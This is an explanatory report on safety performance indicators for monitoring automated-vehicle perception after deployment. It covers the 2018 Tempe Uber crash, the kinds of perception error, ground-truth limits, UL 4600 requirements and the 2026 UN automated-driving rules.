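# Safety performance indicators for monitoring perception quality after deployment

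## How a vehicle perceives the road, and why its errors are hard to see in service

An automated vehicle's perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn raw measurements into a list of the objects, lanes and signs around the vehicle. Before release, developers score this system against recordings in which people have marked what was really there. In ordinary traffic nobody marks anything, so developers have to judge from other signs whether perception is still as good as the tests suggested. Safety performance indicators are a way to do this. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence against a specific safety claim. UL 4600, a voluntary industry standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to continue such measurements in the field.

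On 24 June 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to monitor and report real-world performance continuously, according to UN News (2026). In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety arguments and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (session report, GlobalAutoRegs).

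### One pedestrian, from radar echo to brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo test vehicle running Uber's developmental driving software struck her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software perceived her in the last six seconds before the impact, and the record covers every stage of the pipeline.

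Perception begins with sensor data. Uber's car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detection finds an object in these measurements, and classification assigns it a type, which in Uber's software was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Fusion combines what the different sensors have found. Uber's software favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over old ones. Tracking links successive detections of one object into a track, which the software uses to calculate the object's speed and heading. The software then predicts where the object will go from its class and track, and the planner steers and brakes accordingly.

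| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
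| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The problem was how classification and tracking interacted. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without that history, it often treated the woman as stationary. When it kept the same class for a moment, it assumed she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle does. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

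The system did not predict the pedestrian's path correctly until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design permitted. The software then delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was concerned about false alarms. The human operator, who was there to step in, had been looking down towards her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's inattention as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

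Detection came early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds the car was about 74 metres away, and it needed a little over 40 metres to stop from that speed within the software's braking limits. A count of undetected pedestrians would have shown no error that night.

### The kinds of error, and when they matter

A miss is a real object that the perception system does not report. A false detection, which engineers also call a ghost or a phantom, is a reported object that does not exist. A late detection is a real object that the system reports only after the vehicle should have begun to respond. The remaining errors are reporting an object with the wrong class or the wrong position, where position includes speed, heading and size. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) gives a similar list for a single camera image, which cannot show lateness.

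The boundary between these errors is partly a convention. An evaluation program scores a detector by pairing reported objects with labelled ones. On nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, a pair is valid only if the two centres are within 2 metres of each other. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that an object reported 2.1 metres from its true position counts as a miss, although a real planner might handle it well.

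How much a missed detection matters depends mostly on where the object is. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) set the boundary at the distance a car needs for an emergency stop. This is the braking distance, v²/(2μg), plus the distance travelled during a processing delay t, v·t, plus a fixed allowance of a few metres, where v is speed, μ is the friction of the road and g is gravity. At 30 km/h, with low friction (0.3) and a delay of 0.4 seconds, they calculate 22 metres. Missing a person within that distance is more serious than missing one in a distant crowd. Yet the subset of pedestrians that researchers usually use to compare detectors, selected by visibility and height in pixels, can leave out somebody standing right in front of the car.

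A brief gap in detection can be enough to cause a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway runs in which the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds and then detected it again. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 percent of the runs ended in a collision.

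False detections mostly cause needless braking, which is hazardous when another vehicle is following closely. In one case that Kaul and colleagues examined, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking it called for was moderate at any instant but added up to 26 km/h of lost speed over the episode. Safeguards against phantoms can also make real objects more dangerous, as Uber's one-second delay did.

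Errors in class or position matter when they change what the planner does. If the planner gives cyclists less room than pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist is a safety problem, but otherwise it may be harmless. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes a definition of a safety-critical miss that covers all the error types. Under this definition, a miss is any dangerous situation that the system perceives as safe. The Tempe crash fits, even though the software had a track of some kind on the woman almost throughout.

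Most perception errors are not critical. Kaul and colleagues ran three detection pipelines on two public datasets, counting only cars and trucks, and found that 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Even the number of critical errors overstates the danger, because the calculation ignores lanes. About 90 percent of the missed cars scored as critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. A raw error count is therefore a poor measure of risk, but calculating the more discriminating scores requires knowing what was really there.

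### Ground truth, and where it runs out

Ground truth is a trusted record of what was actually present, against which developers can score perception output. Hoss and colleagues reserve the term for a perfect description of the world and call anything obtainable in practice "reference data", which comes from a source better than the system under test. People usually make reference data by hand, drawing a box around each object in the recorded sensor data. Software helps them by using data recorded both before and after each moment, whereas a moving car has no access to later data. Drones, roadside sensors and precise satellite receivers on other vehicles can also supply reference data. Labels drawn from the car's own sensors will usually miss objects that were hidden from those sensors.

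Labelling objects by hand is feasible for a test set, but not for all the driving a fleet does. According to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), the nuScenes dataset holds 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, with 1.4 million labelled boxes in 23 classes. *VRSO* (2024), a paper on automating the labelling of static objects, estimates that labelling the 12 million boxes in the Waymo Open Dataset took 1,541 eight-hour days, or about six years for one person. It describes such methods as impractical for data that comes back from vehicles daily.

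A car on the road has no reference against which to check its perception. Monitoring software in other machines can often measure the quantity it is checking, as Cheng and colleagues note, but a car depends on perception itself to establish whether an object is in front of it. A wrong output also does not look like a malfunction. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) stress in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that a neural network can give an incorrect output without any fault in code or hardware. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure at any point during the Tempe trip.

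Misses are much harder to notice and count in service than phantoms, and they are also the errors most likely to kill someone. A phantom has an entry in the object list, with a time and a place, and the car may brake or swerve for it. *Failing to Learn* (2017) gives this as a reason why test drivers flag false detections more easily. A missed object has no entry. If the car misses a pedestrian but she steps back, or the car happens to be in the other lane, the log looks exactly like that of an empty road. The raw recording may still show her, if somebody kept it, but an engineer would need a reason to check that particular minute.

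Without ground truth, developers have to look for side effects of perception errors. A proxy is a quantity they can measure that stands in for perception error. An obvious candidate in the Tempe log is the number of times a tracked object changes class. The system classified one object as a vehicle, a bicycle and unknown within three seconds, which reveals an error even if nobody knows what the object was. This kind of proxy misses errors on objects that the system never tracks, because those objects have no recorded class changes.

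### Claims about roads that nobody has labelled

Developers argue for release in a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) summarises UL 4600's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument breaks down into claims, one of which might be that, on lit city streets at up to 45 mph, the perception system detects people crossing outside crosswalks early enough for the car to stop. To support the broader claim that perception performs acceptably, the draft of UL 4600 that Hoss and colleagues reviewed required at least the rates of misses and false detections. Nobody can measure either rate directly once the vehicle is in service.

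The "given environment" is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered pre-mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, without heavy rain or snow. The software enforced only the map boundary, and the operator was responsible for monitoring the weather.

A system with nothing broken can still go wrong inside its ODD when some circumstance exposes a weakness in its design. ISO 21448, the automotive standard on hazards of this type, calls that circumstance a triggering condition. In a crash that Koopman and Widen describe, the triggering condition was an articulated bus. The software of a robotaxi behind the bus detected both halves but tracked only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the rear half that its software had disregarded.

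How often a vehicle meets such conditions depends on exposure, the amount of driving over which one counts events, in miles, hours or encounters. The choice of unit matters a good deal because a test car could drive many miles and have very few chances to miss a pedestrian. At the Tempe crash site, northbound traffic was about 16,800 vehicles a day, but a 24-hour count on the same stretch found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, and the NTSB thought even that was high because of a musical event nearby.

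Pre-release testing cannot settle these claims for good, partly because a test set holds a finite number of scenes and misses most of the rare ones. Developers score a detector on one dataset and assume that it represents all later conditions, an assumption that Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, say does not hold in practice. Inferring performance between tested conditions is also risky because, as Hoss and colleagues warn, a slight change in the weather can sharply change a detector's output. There is also some evidence that the kinds of error differ between benchmarks and deployment. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced misses in two common detectors to the internal component that had failed, and found a significantly different mix of causes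 on benchmark images than in robotics deployments. They did not study road fleets in service, so their finding is a reason for caution about benchmark figures more than a measurement of how wrong those figures are.

After testing, streets get new layouts and new kinds of vehicle, and the software changes too, often by the developer's choice. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software and told investigators that this version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres. This was an improvement, but on a case the engineers already knew about. An error rate measured on one version is only indirect evidence about the next, and an update can worsen performance in situations that nobody thought to replay.

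Monitoring in service tries to cover this remainder. It starts from a claim, such as the one above about people crossing outside crosswalks. Late detections can't be counted directly, so the developer chooses a proxy, such as how often a pedestrian's track first appears inside the stopping distance, and sets a threshold for it, for illustration one such event per 1,000 encounters. The developer then has to decide whether the observed count is a warning or bad luck. If the true rate is exactly at that threshold, about 8 percent of batches of 1,000 encounters will still contain three or more events, so three events could be either. If the developer takes them seriously, engineers pull the recordings and label them by hand to find out whether the detector was slow or whether a child had run out from behind a van. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's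 briefing on the draft UN rules, describes a similar duty to investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences and feed the lessons back into the hazard analysis. The developer may then retrain the detector, narrow the ODD or make a more modest claim. If the detector is retrained, the exposure gathered so far comes from a version of the software that is no longer on the road.

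## What UL 4600 requires of a safety performance indicator

UL 4600 counts a metric as a safety performance indicator (SPI) only if its values come from measurement and it has a threshold that a safety claim depends on. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, take this definition from the standard's 2023 text. The first edition, issued in April 2020, defined an SPI more loosely, as any performance metric specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, worried that people would apply the label to metrics with little bearing on safety, and proposed the wording now in the standard.

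The metric in the definition is a value, often a rate such as incidents per million kilometres, and "evidence" means that somebody measured it. A miss rate that engineers derive from a theoretical model of the camera doesn't qualify. The threshold can be a single number or something much more complicated, such as the boundary of a safety envelope, as long as comparing the value with it gives a true or false result. Koopman and Kane call a false result an SPI violation. A metric is an SPI only if it has such a threshold and a particular claim in the safety case depends on the comparison.

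Their example of a number that falls short is a false negative rate of 1 percent on camera 1. Whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors contribute and where the vehicle drives. Suppose the car also has a lidar that misses 1 percent of pedestrians. If the two sensors' misses are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 cases. If both tend to miss the same people, such as those half hidden by parked cars, they could jointly miss as many as one in 100. The risk can therefore differ by a factor of up to 100 for the same camera false negative rate.

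It also matters whether the 1 percent refers to frames or to pedestrians. If a camera drops one frame in 100 at random, it loses a pedestrian for a fraction of a second, and the tracking software can usually fill the gap. Failing to detect one pedestrian in 100 at all is a far worse defect. The figure becomes an SPI once the developer has written a claim that relies on it and has argued elsewhere in the safety case that the claimed limit is tolerable given the lidar. The claim might be, for instance, that camera 1 misses at most 2 percent of pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight.

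### Performance metrics, on-board monitors and SPIs

Engineers usually call an ordinary performance metric a key performance indicator, or KPI. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about smoothness, and rough cornering may correlate with crashes because sloppy control could cause both. Smoothness is still a KPI unless a claim in the safety case depends on it. A detector's overall benchmark score is usually a KPI as well. Engineers can use it to see whether a new version beats the old one, but few safety arguments would fail because the score fell by a point.

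An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, the on-board software that checks the vehicle as it drives and can make it slow down or stop. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the robotaxi company Zoox, a "robot monitor" that is meant to assess the vehicle's overall health across hardware and software. A monitor has to act on one vehicle within seconds, but there is nothing a single vehicle can do about many SPI violations, and some can be seen only in the fleet's history. For example, if the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, a car that has such an incident may still be within that limit, and only the rest of the fleet's record can show whether there have been too many.

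A monitor can still supply data for an SPI. The number of times it unexpectedly triggers a fail-safe is a reasonable metric, and Ratiu and colleagues use it as an example.

The term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) comes from aviation, where it refers to metrics on operations and on the activities of a safety management system (an organisation's processes for finding and controlling risk). UL 4600 extends the term to technical metrics and to the design phase, so defects per thousand lines of code can also be an SPI.

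### Chapter 16, and the parts of the standard that lean on it

The core of UL 4600 is a long list of what a safety case must address. Numbered clauses set the topics, and each contains "prompt elements", which include mandatory items, recommended items and known pitfalls. Chapter 16, on metrics and SPIs, first requires the developer to build SPIs into the safety case (clause 16.1.1). Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how to define them. The developer must then collect violations and the underlying metric data (16.3.1) and use them to improve the product (16.3.2). Under clause 16.3.3, the developer also uses data from outside the SPIs to test and improve how well the SPIs predict.

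The rule that most affects perception is in a note, 16.2.2.6.2, which makes it unacceptable to rely on lagging indicators alone. Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already occurred, such as collisions. Leading indicators are supposed to warn beforehand, and Koopman and Kane's example is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor channel fails to detect. A developer who tracked only collisions with pedestrians would not learn of a weak detector until somebody was hurt, and because such collisions are rare, the first one might not be enough to reveal the weakness.

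A leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm, and nobody can know for certain that it does before the fleet has driven. Clause 6.5.1, on risk mitigation, therefore includes a highly recommended step in which the developer estimates the remaining risk from leading metrics, compares the estimate with later results from the lagging metrics, and keeps recalibrating.

Chapter 9 also requires the developer to link SPI data to the configuration that produced them, so that late detections from two software versions aren't pooled by accident. Chapter 14 requires a developer who updates the software to consider whether the SPIs need updating too. Chapter 5 calls for SPIs where the evidence concerns something that is hard to reproduce, as many perception failures are.

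UL 4600 is voluntary, and UL states that it contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. It includes many examples of SPIs but lets the developer choose the thresholds. An independent assessor must review the safety case. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), an unofficial guide by a principal contributor, explains that the assessor may come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team carry out the detailed technical assessment. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any third party.

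In principle, then, two companies could set thresholds for late pedestrian detection that differ by a factor of ten and both conform, and outsiders would not know about the difference. The argument for allowing this is that a fixed number would make little sense across vehicles with different sensors, speeds and streets, as the example of camera 1 suggests. But outsiders learn very little from the statement "we have SPIs under UL 4600" unless they also know which claims the SPIs cover and where the thresholds lie.

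UL revises the standard continually. After the 2020 edition, a second version went to the voting committee for review in August 2021, and Koopman expected updates every year or two. The clause numbers here are from the 2023 text and may have changed since.

### Building an indicator for pedestrians

A safety claim might be that the perception system detects pedestrians in time to stop. Schubert and colleagues work through a similar case, a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability of a missed detection, so the perception engineers have to propose proxies for it. Their candidates are estimates of the neural network's uncertainty, and outside conditions known to affect perception, such as weather, time of day and speed. The example below uses a different proxy, the distance at which the software first has a usable track of the pedestrian. Its numbers are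 invented, except those that come from physics.

The developer has to convert "in time to stop" into a distance. At 45 mph, the stopping-distance formula from the previous section gives about 38 metres on dry asphalt (friction of 0.7) and 77 metres on a slippery road (friction of 0.3), with a delay of 0.4 seconds and no extra allowance. If the software first tracks a pedestrian at 50 metres, the vehicle can therefore stop in time on a dry road but not on a slippery one. The developer can estimate friction for each encounter, which adds another source of error, or always assume the slippery value, which makes the indicator count many harmless cases.

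"Detects" must be defined just as carefully. An indicator based on the first track would have counted the Tempe encounter as a success, but the planner needed a track with roughly the right predicted path. So the developer might record the distance at which the software begins to predict, correctly and without interruption, that the person will enter the car's lane. For anyone the system tracks, the developer can check this afterwards without labels, because the later part of the track shows where the person went.

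The developer next measures exposure by counting encounters, because miles are a poor unit here. We can define an encounter as a pedestrian track that enters the car's lane within 100 metres ahead. The metric is the number of encounters with a late detection divided by the total number of encounters. The perception system supplies both numbers, so a person it never tracks is missing from both. If the system tracks one pedestrian late and ten not at all in 1,000 real encounters, the indicator will show one late detection in 990 encounters, although the system failed in 11 of 1,000.

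The threshold should follow from the safety case. Suppose the developer has argued that one collision of this type per 100 million kilometres is tolerable, and the fleet meets one crossing pedestrian every 10 kilometres. The fleet would then have 10 million encounters per tolerated collision. If one late detection in 10,000 ends in a collision, because most people step back or the car has room to swerve, the threshold is 10,000 late detections per 10 million encounters, or one in 1,000.

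The least certain figure in that chain is the 1 in 10,000. Before launch it is an estimate from simulation or human crash data, and if the true value is 1 in 1,000, the threshold is ten times too lenient. The recalibration step in clause 6.5.1 is meant to correct such errors, but it requires data on collisions, or at least near misses. How many encounters are needed for a reliable observed rate is a separate statistical question.

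The developer should also decide in advance how to respond to a violation. Ratiu and colleagues list options ranging from larger safety margins, such as a lower speed, to closing off certain areas, to grounding the fleet. Lowering the fleet's speed limit from 45 to 35 mph cuts the stopping distance on a slippery road from 77 to 48 metres, so a detector that reliably finds people at 50 metres becomes adequate again while engineers look for the cause.

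The time available to respond to a worsening indicator also depends on the size of the fleet. A thousand cars, each driving 200 kilometres a day, would have 20,000 encounters daily. If the late-detection rate doubles to two in 1,000, the fleet will have 40 late detections a day and, on the assumptions above, a collision about every 250 days. Ten thousand cars would have a collision about every 25 days, so a month-long review would be dangerous for them, though tolerable for the smaller fleet.

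All of this requires the perception software to export the data. In autotech.agil, a German research project with four prototype vehicles, Schubert and colleagues found that it was often unclear who needed what information from which component. They advise choosing indicators early because the choice affects interfaces, processors and which sensors to install. If nobody asks the perception team to log the distance of each first usable track, for example, the safety team can't compute the indicator later.

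### Violations and silence

In principle, an SPI's metric stays within its threshold if the claim is true, so a metric outside the threshold refutes the claim. A metric within the threshold doesn't prove the claim. Ratiu and colleagues describe an SPI as an incomplete estimate of the claim's negation, meaning that it detects only some of the ways in which the claim can be false.

Koopman and Kane are slightly more generous, saying that an SPI that comes out true supports the claim. How much support it gives depends on exposure and on whether the metric would have detected the failure in question. A fleet whose true rate of late detection is one in 100, ten times the threshold above, still has a 37 percent chance of recording none in its first 100 encounters. The pedestrian indicator would record no late detections for people whom the software never tracks, however many of them the fleet encountered.

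A violation of a perception SPI can be weaker evidence against the claim than the definition suggests. Koopman and Kane write that a violation falsifies the claim, which is fair for a directly measured quantity with plenty of data. But a proxy can cross its threshold for reasons unrelated to the claim. If a school opens along the route and children begin to run out from between parked cars, late first tracks will become more common even though the detector is as good as before. The count may also cross the threshold by chance. A proxy violation is better treated as a strong reason to examine the recordings. It still counts against the claim until somebody has explained it, since otherwise a developer could dismiss every alarm as noise.

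An SPI violation can expose a fault in the safety case even when the detector works properly. If children at the new school are now the main cause of late tracks, the detector may be fine, but the assumption about how often people emerge at short range was wrong, and the car may need to drive more slowly there. Koopman and Kane see finding such faults as the purpose of SPIs. A violation reveals that a safety case the developer believed was complete overlooks a reason why a claim might fail or relies on an assumption that doesn't hold on real roads.

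### Testing whether the indicators work

The standard contains many examples of SPIs, but Ratiu and colleagues found that the reasoning for why a set of them should keep a vehicle safe was mostly implicit. They wrote out that reasoning as a separate safety argument. Its top claim is that the SPIs, as part of the developer's safety management system, keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This depends on the developer defining the right SPIs, collecting and analysing violations quickly enough, and responding adequately.

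Defining the SPIs is the most demanding part of the argument. The developer needs lagging SPIs that capture every vehicle-level incident, loss and near miss, leading SPIs that predict losses early enough for people to react, and coverage of all the important branches of the safety case. A full safety case is so large that only some of its claims can realistically have an SPI. In the analysis, the developer must find a root cause for each violation and search the wider data for trends and correlations. The developer can respond by changing the vehicle (software, training data), its operation, or the safety case and the SPIs.

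The paper then lists eleven "challenge claims", each describing a way that part of its argument could be false. It also proposes eight "meta-SPIs", which monitor for evidence that a challenge is correct.

| Doubt about the SPIs | Pattern that a meta-SPI looks for |
|---|---|
| In an open, changing world no set of SPIs is sufficient | A loss occurs and no SPI lower in the safety case has crossed its threshold |
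| SPIs overlook violations, predict poorly or leave branches uncovered | An SPI on a high-level claim crosses its threshold while those beneath it stay quiet |
| Leading SPIs give too little time to react | The same SPI crosses its threshold again before engineers have analysed the previous violation |
| Engineers cannot identify the cause in time | An analysis ends without a conclusive cause |
| Correlations and other field data do not reveal what changed | Violations continue and the additional data offer no insight |
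| The response is late or ineffective | The same SPI crosses its threshold again after the response |
| Revised SPIs are no better than the old ones | High-level violations still come as a surprise |
| Restricting operation does not prevent losses | Violations continue under the restriction |

The top row applies to the Tempe crash, where a count of undetected pedestrians would have given no warning. The correct conclusion would have been that the safety case lacked an indicator for unstable classification or late path prediction.

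This scheme is sensible, but there are reasons for caution. The meta-SPI in the top row is meant to check the leading indicators, but it is itself a lagging indicator because it can't show anything until a loss occurs. The meta-SPIs on overlapping violations and inconclusive analyses are more promising, since they can reveal an overloaded or baffled safety team before anyone is hurt. None of the eight has a numerical threshold. Some don't need one, because a single loss without warning is bad enough. But every fleet will have a few violations whose cause remains unclear, and somebody has to decide whether two in a hundred is normal or alarming. Without that threshold, the meta-SPI on inconclusive analyses is still a metric by Koopman and Kane's test, not an SPI.

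Ratiu and colleagues call their work an initial step and leave the validation of meta-SPIs for later. They also don't claim to have answered the most basic challenge, which is that no set of indicators can be sufficient in an open world. A developer can use meta-SPIs to discover that a set is insufficient and then add to it.

### The monitoring duty in the UN rules of 2026

The UN rules on automated driving make in-service monitoring a legal duty wherever governments apply them, and require part of the results to be reported to the authorities. The rules exist as two parallel texts because two treaties govern vehicle regulation. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose parties recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety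 regulator NHTSA, explains that signatories are expected to begin incorporating all or part of such a regulation into national rules, and must give a written reason if they find they can't.

Regulation No. 185, voted on in June, will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to do so. UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month.

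Both texts require a safety case, as UL 4600 does, and an audited safety management system. But their monitoring duty, unlike an SPI, centres on reportable events, or "occurrences", and apparently not on measures of perception such as a miss rate. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a regime in which manufacturers report "critical" and "significant" occurrences. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group of carmakers and suppliers, also described periodic reports in its February comments on the draft global regulation. It said the thresholds for critical occurrences included injuries needing medical attention and vehicles that had to be towed away.

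The Alliance thought these thresholds too broad. A person who gets a bandage from a pharmacy might count as having received medical attention, and an automated car may need a tow truck after a minor collision that damages a sensor. The Alliance has an interest in a narrower rule because its members would have to file the reports, but its point about towing is fair. Both thresholds also measure the consequences of a crash, so a near miss that could have killed someone would meet neither.

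A perception problem that hasn't caused a crash is most likely to become reportable as a "performance issue". The engineering society SAE proposed that the official guidance should treat a deviation, degradation or limitation in the system's capabilities as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it poses such a risk within the declared operational design domain (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A detector that has started to miss cyclists in heavy rain could meet that description. The manufacturer would first need something like a leading SPI to notice the misses and estimate how common they are.

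The plans for revising the rules are the clearest sign that the rules do not yet require leading indicators. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed candidate amendments for the next phase of work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, these include leading safety performance indicators, occurrence classes with objective and measurable criteria, and explicit feedback from findings to corrective action and review of the approval. The United Kingdom submitted its own list of defects, including a definition of "critical occurrence" that it considers logically inconsistent. Another working paper proposed adding references on SPIs to the guidance document, including an SAE standard on driving performance metrics. The guidance explains the rules and creates no new obligations.

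| | UL 4600 | UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Legal duty where governments apply them |
| What the developer monitors | Metrics tied to claims in the safety case | Reportable occurrences and performance in service |
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer | The rules, for critical occurrences |
| Leading indicators | Required | Candidate amendment |
| Who sees the results | The developer and an independent assessor | Authorities |

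Authorities will see occurrence reports that a company under UL 4600 could keep to itself. Those reports mostly concern harm that has already happened, though, whereas UL 4600's indicators can also reveal problems before harm occurs. California's disengagement reports were an earlier attempt to give a regulator data other than crash counts.

If the UN rules eventually include leading indicators, the first ones may have little to do with perception. A second Commission paper from October reports tests of measures of distance and time between road users, using SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary people's driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it ranks the crash as more dangerous in 88 percent of random pairs of one crash and one normal stretch. Time to collision scored 0.832. These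 are respectable results, but they come from human drivers in cars fitted with research instruments. An automated car would normally calculate its following distance from its own list of objects. If it fails to detect the vehicle in front, it will record either no following distance or the longer distance to the next vehicle ahead.

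## How a proxy is checked against the truth

To learn how often a proxy misleads, a developer has to sample the driving, work out what was really on the road, and compare that with what the proxy indicated at the time.

The developer can get this after-the-fact truth from human labels, larger models that process the whole recording offline, or the vehicle's own later observations. All three contain errors, some of which make the proxy look better than it is.

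### What human labellers overlook

Proxies are usually checked against human labels, but people overlook many objects. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts search images from well-known datasets for visible objects without a label. The original labels missed 11.1 percent of the objects in Cityscapes, a set of European street scenes, and 41.5 percent in KITTI, an older set from Karlsruhe.

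The KITTI figure is less serious for this purpose than it sounds, because it includes areas that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care", and many of the missing objects were small, partly hidden or in dense groups. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, missing labels equalled 3.6 percent of the original number in Cityscapes and 2.4 percent in KITTI. Those rates are still high if the aim is to find a detector's misses at a rate of one in 1,000. The researchers' own procedure, in which several people searched each image in turn, left 3.8 percent of visible objects in Cityscapes without a label.

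Labels can also be in the wrong place. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second per scan, during which a car at motorway speed travels three metres. If an annotator fits a box to points from the start of the scan but the label is timestamped at the end, the box sits behind the car's true position. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place, with fast objects the worst affected. Under the two-metre matching rule that nuScenes uses, an error of that size would cause a correct detection to be counted as both a missed object and a false detection.

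Hoss and colleagues point out that labels made from the car's own recordings also provide no independent check on the sensor hardware or its position on the vehicle. An outside viewpoint can make the labels much more accurate. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) added data from an overhead drone to an automatic method for labelling lidar data, and the method's average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false detections, rose from 30 to 83. Flying a drone over every car in a fleet is impractical, but a developer could use one on a few streets to find out what the ordinary labels miss.

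### Offline models, and the errors they share with the car

A model that runs offline can be larger and slower than the one in the car, and it can use frames recorded after the moment it is analysing. *MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Qualcomm, describes a way to use those later frames. An ordinary tracker first processes the recording using only past frames, so when a car disappears behind a lorry, it has to drop the track or guess where the car is going. A second pass then runs backwards through the complete recording and corrects each position using later frames. It joins tracks that an obstruction had split, and it fills a gap only if the acceleration this implies is physically possible for the object. It also deletes tracks whose lidar points look like something else, such as part of a building.

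The whole system missed 578 cars on KITTI, compared with 1,252 for the published tracker it extends. On Waymo's public dataset, the share of missed objects fell only from 18.04 to 17.35 percent. Ahuja and colleagues observe that refinement "cannot manufacture detections it was not given". The backward pass can fill the gap in a track when the detector loses a pedestrian and finds her again, but there is no track to extend if the detector never reports her.

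A developer can get around that limit by running a stronger detector on the raw recording. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) combined many frames to label objects automatically, and *DetZero* (2023) reported that its labels beat average human ones on five Waymo sequences. Those 20-second sequences total less than two minutes of driving, far too little to include rare misses. The human labels were also an imprecise standard, since the 2021 study found that different people's boxes for the same object overlapped by only about 81 percent.

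A more recent comparison covers far more varied driving. In *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) ran a standard detector on dashcam videos from 238 countries and territories, and one of them checked 480 frames by eye. All 1,296 boxes were correct, but another 423 objects had no box. The automatic labels therefore covered 75 percent of the objects. The rate was 77 percent for people, 60 percent for trucks and 31 percent for traffic lights. A car company's offline model should do considerably better, because this detector worked on compressed YouTube video from a single camera and the check used only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.7. Still, labels that miss a quarter of objects are poorly suited to finding another system's misses, even when every box is correct.

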